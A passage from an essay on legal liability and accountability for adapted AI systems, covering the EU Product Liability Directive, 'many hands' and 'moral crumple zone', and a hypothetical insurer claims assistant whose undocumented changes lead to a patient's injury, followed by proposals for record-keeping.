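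Under the 1985 directive, manufacturers could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, including a software update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it makes the change itself, authorises or consents to someone else's change, or can supply updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

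Close collaboration therefore has opposite effects in the two legal systems. A long exchange in which officials approved the disputed feature gives a US military contractor protection from liability. A European manufacturer that retrains a model for its customer every month, or consents to the customer doing so, extends the period for which it is liable. Anthropic can't access a model that the Pentagon has installed. A commercial supplier in that position would have less control over its model, but perhaps still enough to remain liable if it could offer new versions.

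The directive compensates people only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Discrimination or financial loss alone is not enough, so the directive wouldn't help an applicant in Mobley's position. No contract can take away a victim's claim. Where two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then settle their shares between themselves.

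### Many hands, and the nearest pair

Compensation doesn't settle who should answer for a decision. *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes several barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer failures. One is "many hands", an idea from the study of government. When many people contribute to a harm, perhaps none of them decided on it or could have foreseen it alone. Another barrier is that software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming responsibility for what the programs do. The paper's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty software, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of the early reports.

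Joint liability answers part of Nissenbaum's concern, because the patient no longer has to work out which company made the mistake. But she distinguished liability, which starts from what the victim needs, from accountability, which requires someone to explain what they did. Under joint liability, two insured companies can split a payment without finding out why a safeguard disappeared.

People often blame whoever was closest to an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot while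 receiving confusing signals. The idea shouldn't excuse every operator, since some are careless. It helps to ask whether the operator had the time, information and authority to act differently.

Lucy Suchman, who later criticised Project Maven over how weapons identify targets, objected in *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (2002) to "design from nowhere", in which developers treat themselves as detached from the places where people use their products. She wanted designers to recognise their own position in a network of working relationships and take responsibility for it. Forward-deployed engineers are better placed to do that than colleagues at headquarters. But an engineer who sits beside a claims manager may feel responsible to that manager and never think about the patient.

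### A rejected prescription

Suppose the insurer launches its claims assistant in January 2028, when all these rules are in force except those for AI in already regulated products. By October the insurer and the developer have made four changes.

| Change | Who asked | Who approved | Test beforehand | What remains on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to pharmacy records | Insurer's head of claims | Both companies | Privacy review | Signed amendment |
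| Instruction to recommend rejecting unusually high doses | A claims manager, in conversation | Nobody on record | 200 old claims | Edited prompt with the engineer's name |
| Retraining on 2,000 old letters through the developer's service | Insurer's correspondence team | Automatic check | Writing quality | Version number |
| Approval of rejections in batches | Reviewers | A product manager | None | "Interface improvements" in the release notes |

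One Friday the assistant recommends rejecting a claim for an epilepsy drug because the dose is unusually high. It doesn't add a note telling the reviewer to check with the patient's doctor, as it would have before the retraining. The reviewer approves the rejection along with 49 others. The patient can't afford the drug, goes without it for eight days, has a seizure and breaks her hip.

If she lives in the United States and the insurer is a private company, the government contractor defence is irrelevant. If the insurer were a military health scheme, the defence would help the developer only slightly. The Ninth Circuit limits it to military equipment, and a claims assistant is hardly that. A court that applied the defence more broadly would still ask whether an official had considered the features that failed. An official may have considered the instruction about doses, but nobody considered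 the missing note because nobody knew it was missing.

She can use the Workday case more as an analogy than as the basis for a claim, because the statutes behind it concern employment. If a court applied the same reasoning to insurance, the Friday batches would be good evidence that the insurer had in practice delegated the rejections to the software.

In Europe, the AI Act may not cover this assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, and public bodies' decisions about healthcare benefits. A private insurer's decision on a single claim is probably neither. If a public health fund used the same assistant, the four changes would support different conclusions about who the provider is, including the two that together caused the injury. The developer's engineer wrote the instruction about doses, which would leave the developer as provider.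 The fund's retraining might make the fund the provider, if the developer hadn't planned for the retraining and it made the system noncompliant.

Her best chance is the Product Liability Directive, which covers injuries such as her broken hip. The developer would object that its software only gave advice about a payment and that a person made the decision. A court might accept the objection about payment advice, since the link between a payment recommendation and a seizure is unusually indirect for a product case. The objection about the human decision is weaker, because another party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. The developer's engineer wrote the instruction and its service did the retraining, so both were probably within the developer's control. She could also pursue the insurer under her policy and national law.

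The insurer's own inquiry would probably begin with the reviewer, whose name is on the rejection. The reviewer had a few seconds for each claim and no note that this one was different.

### What the record would have to contain

The file on these changes is good enough to show that something changed, but not who decided that the risk was acceptable. A record that could settle the matter would contain:

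- **The full version.** This means the weights, prompt, tools and permissions, with the dates they were in use. The companies should keep old versions in working order, so that an investigator can run the patient's claim through each and see when the note disappeared.
- **The requester and the reason.** An engineer should write down a spoken request the same day, in the manager's own words. "Too many overdoses get through" and "we're paying for too many expensive prescriptions" could lead to the same instruction.
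- **The approver and what they considered.** A signature proves little, as General Dynamics discovered. The entry should name the feature, the harm it might cause and any alternative that the approver rejected.
- **The tests.** The record should include failed runs and the tests that nobody ran, and compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one.
- **Known dangers.** Each side should note what it told the other and when, because both the contractor's defence and the customer's decision to keep using the system may depend on it.
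- **The individual decision.** A log should link each rejection to the version that recommended it, the reviewer who approved it and the time the reviewer spent.

Version-control software already captures much of this for code and prompts. Writing down reasons takes longer, perhaps a few minutes for each change. Companies also have a self-interested reason not to keep a candid record, since it is useful to the other side's lawyers. The new directive reduces the advantage of having no record. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut that presumption.

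The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for automatic logs is generally six months. A person injured by a product normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The patient could sue within that period and find that the insurer had lawfully deleted the log of the Friday batch.
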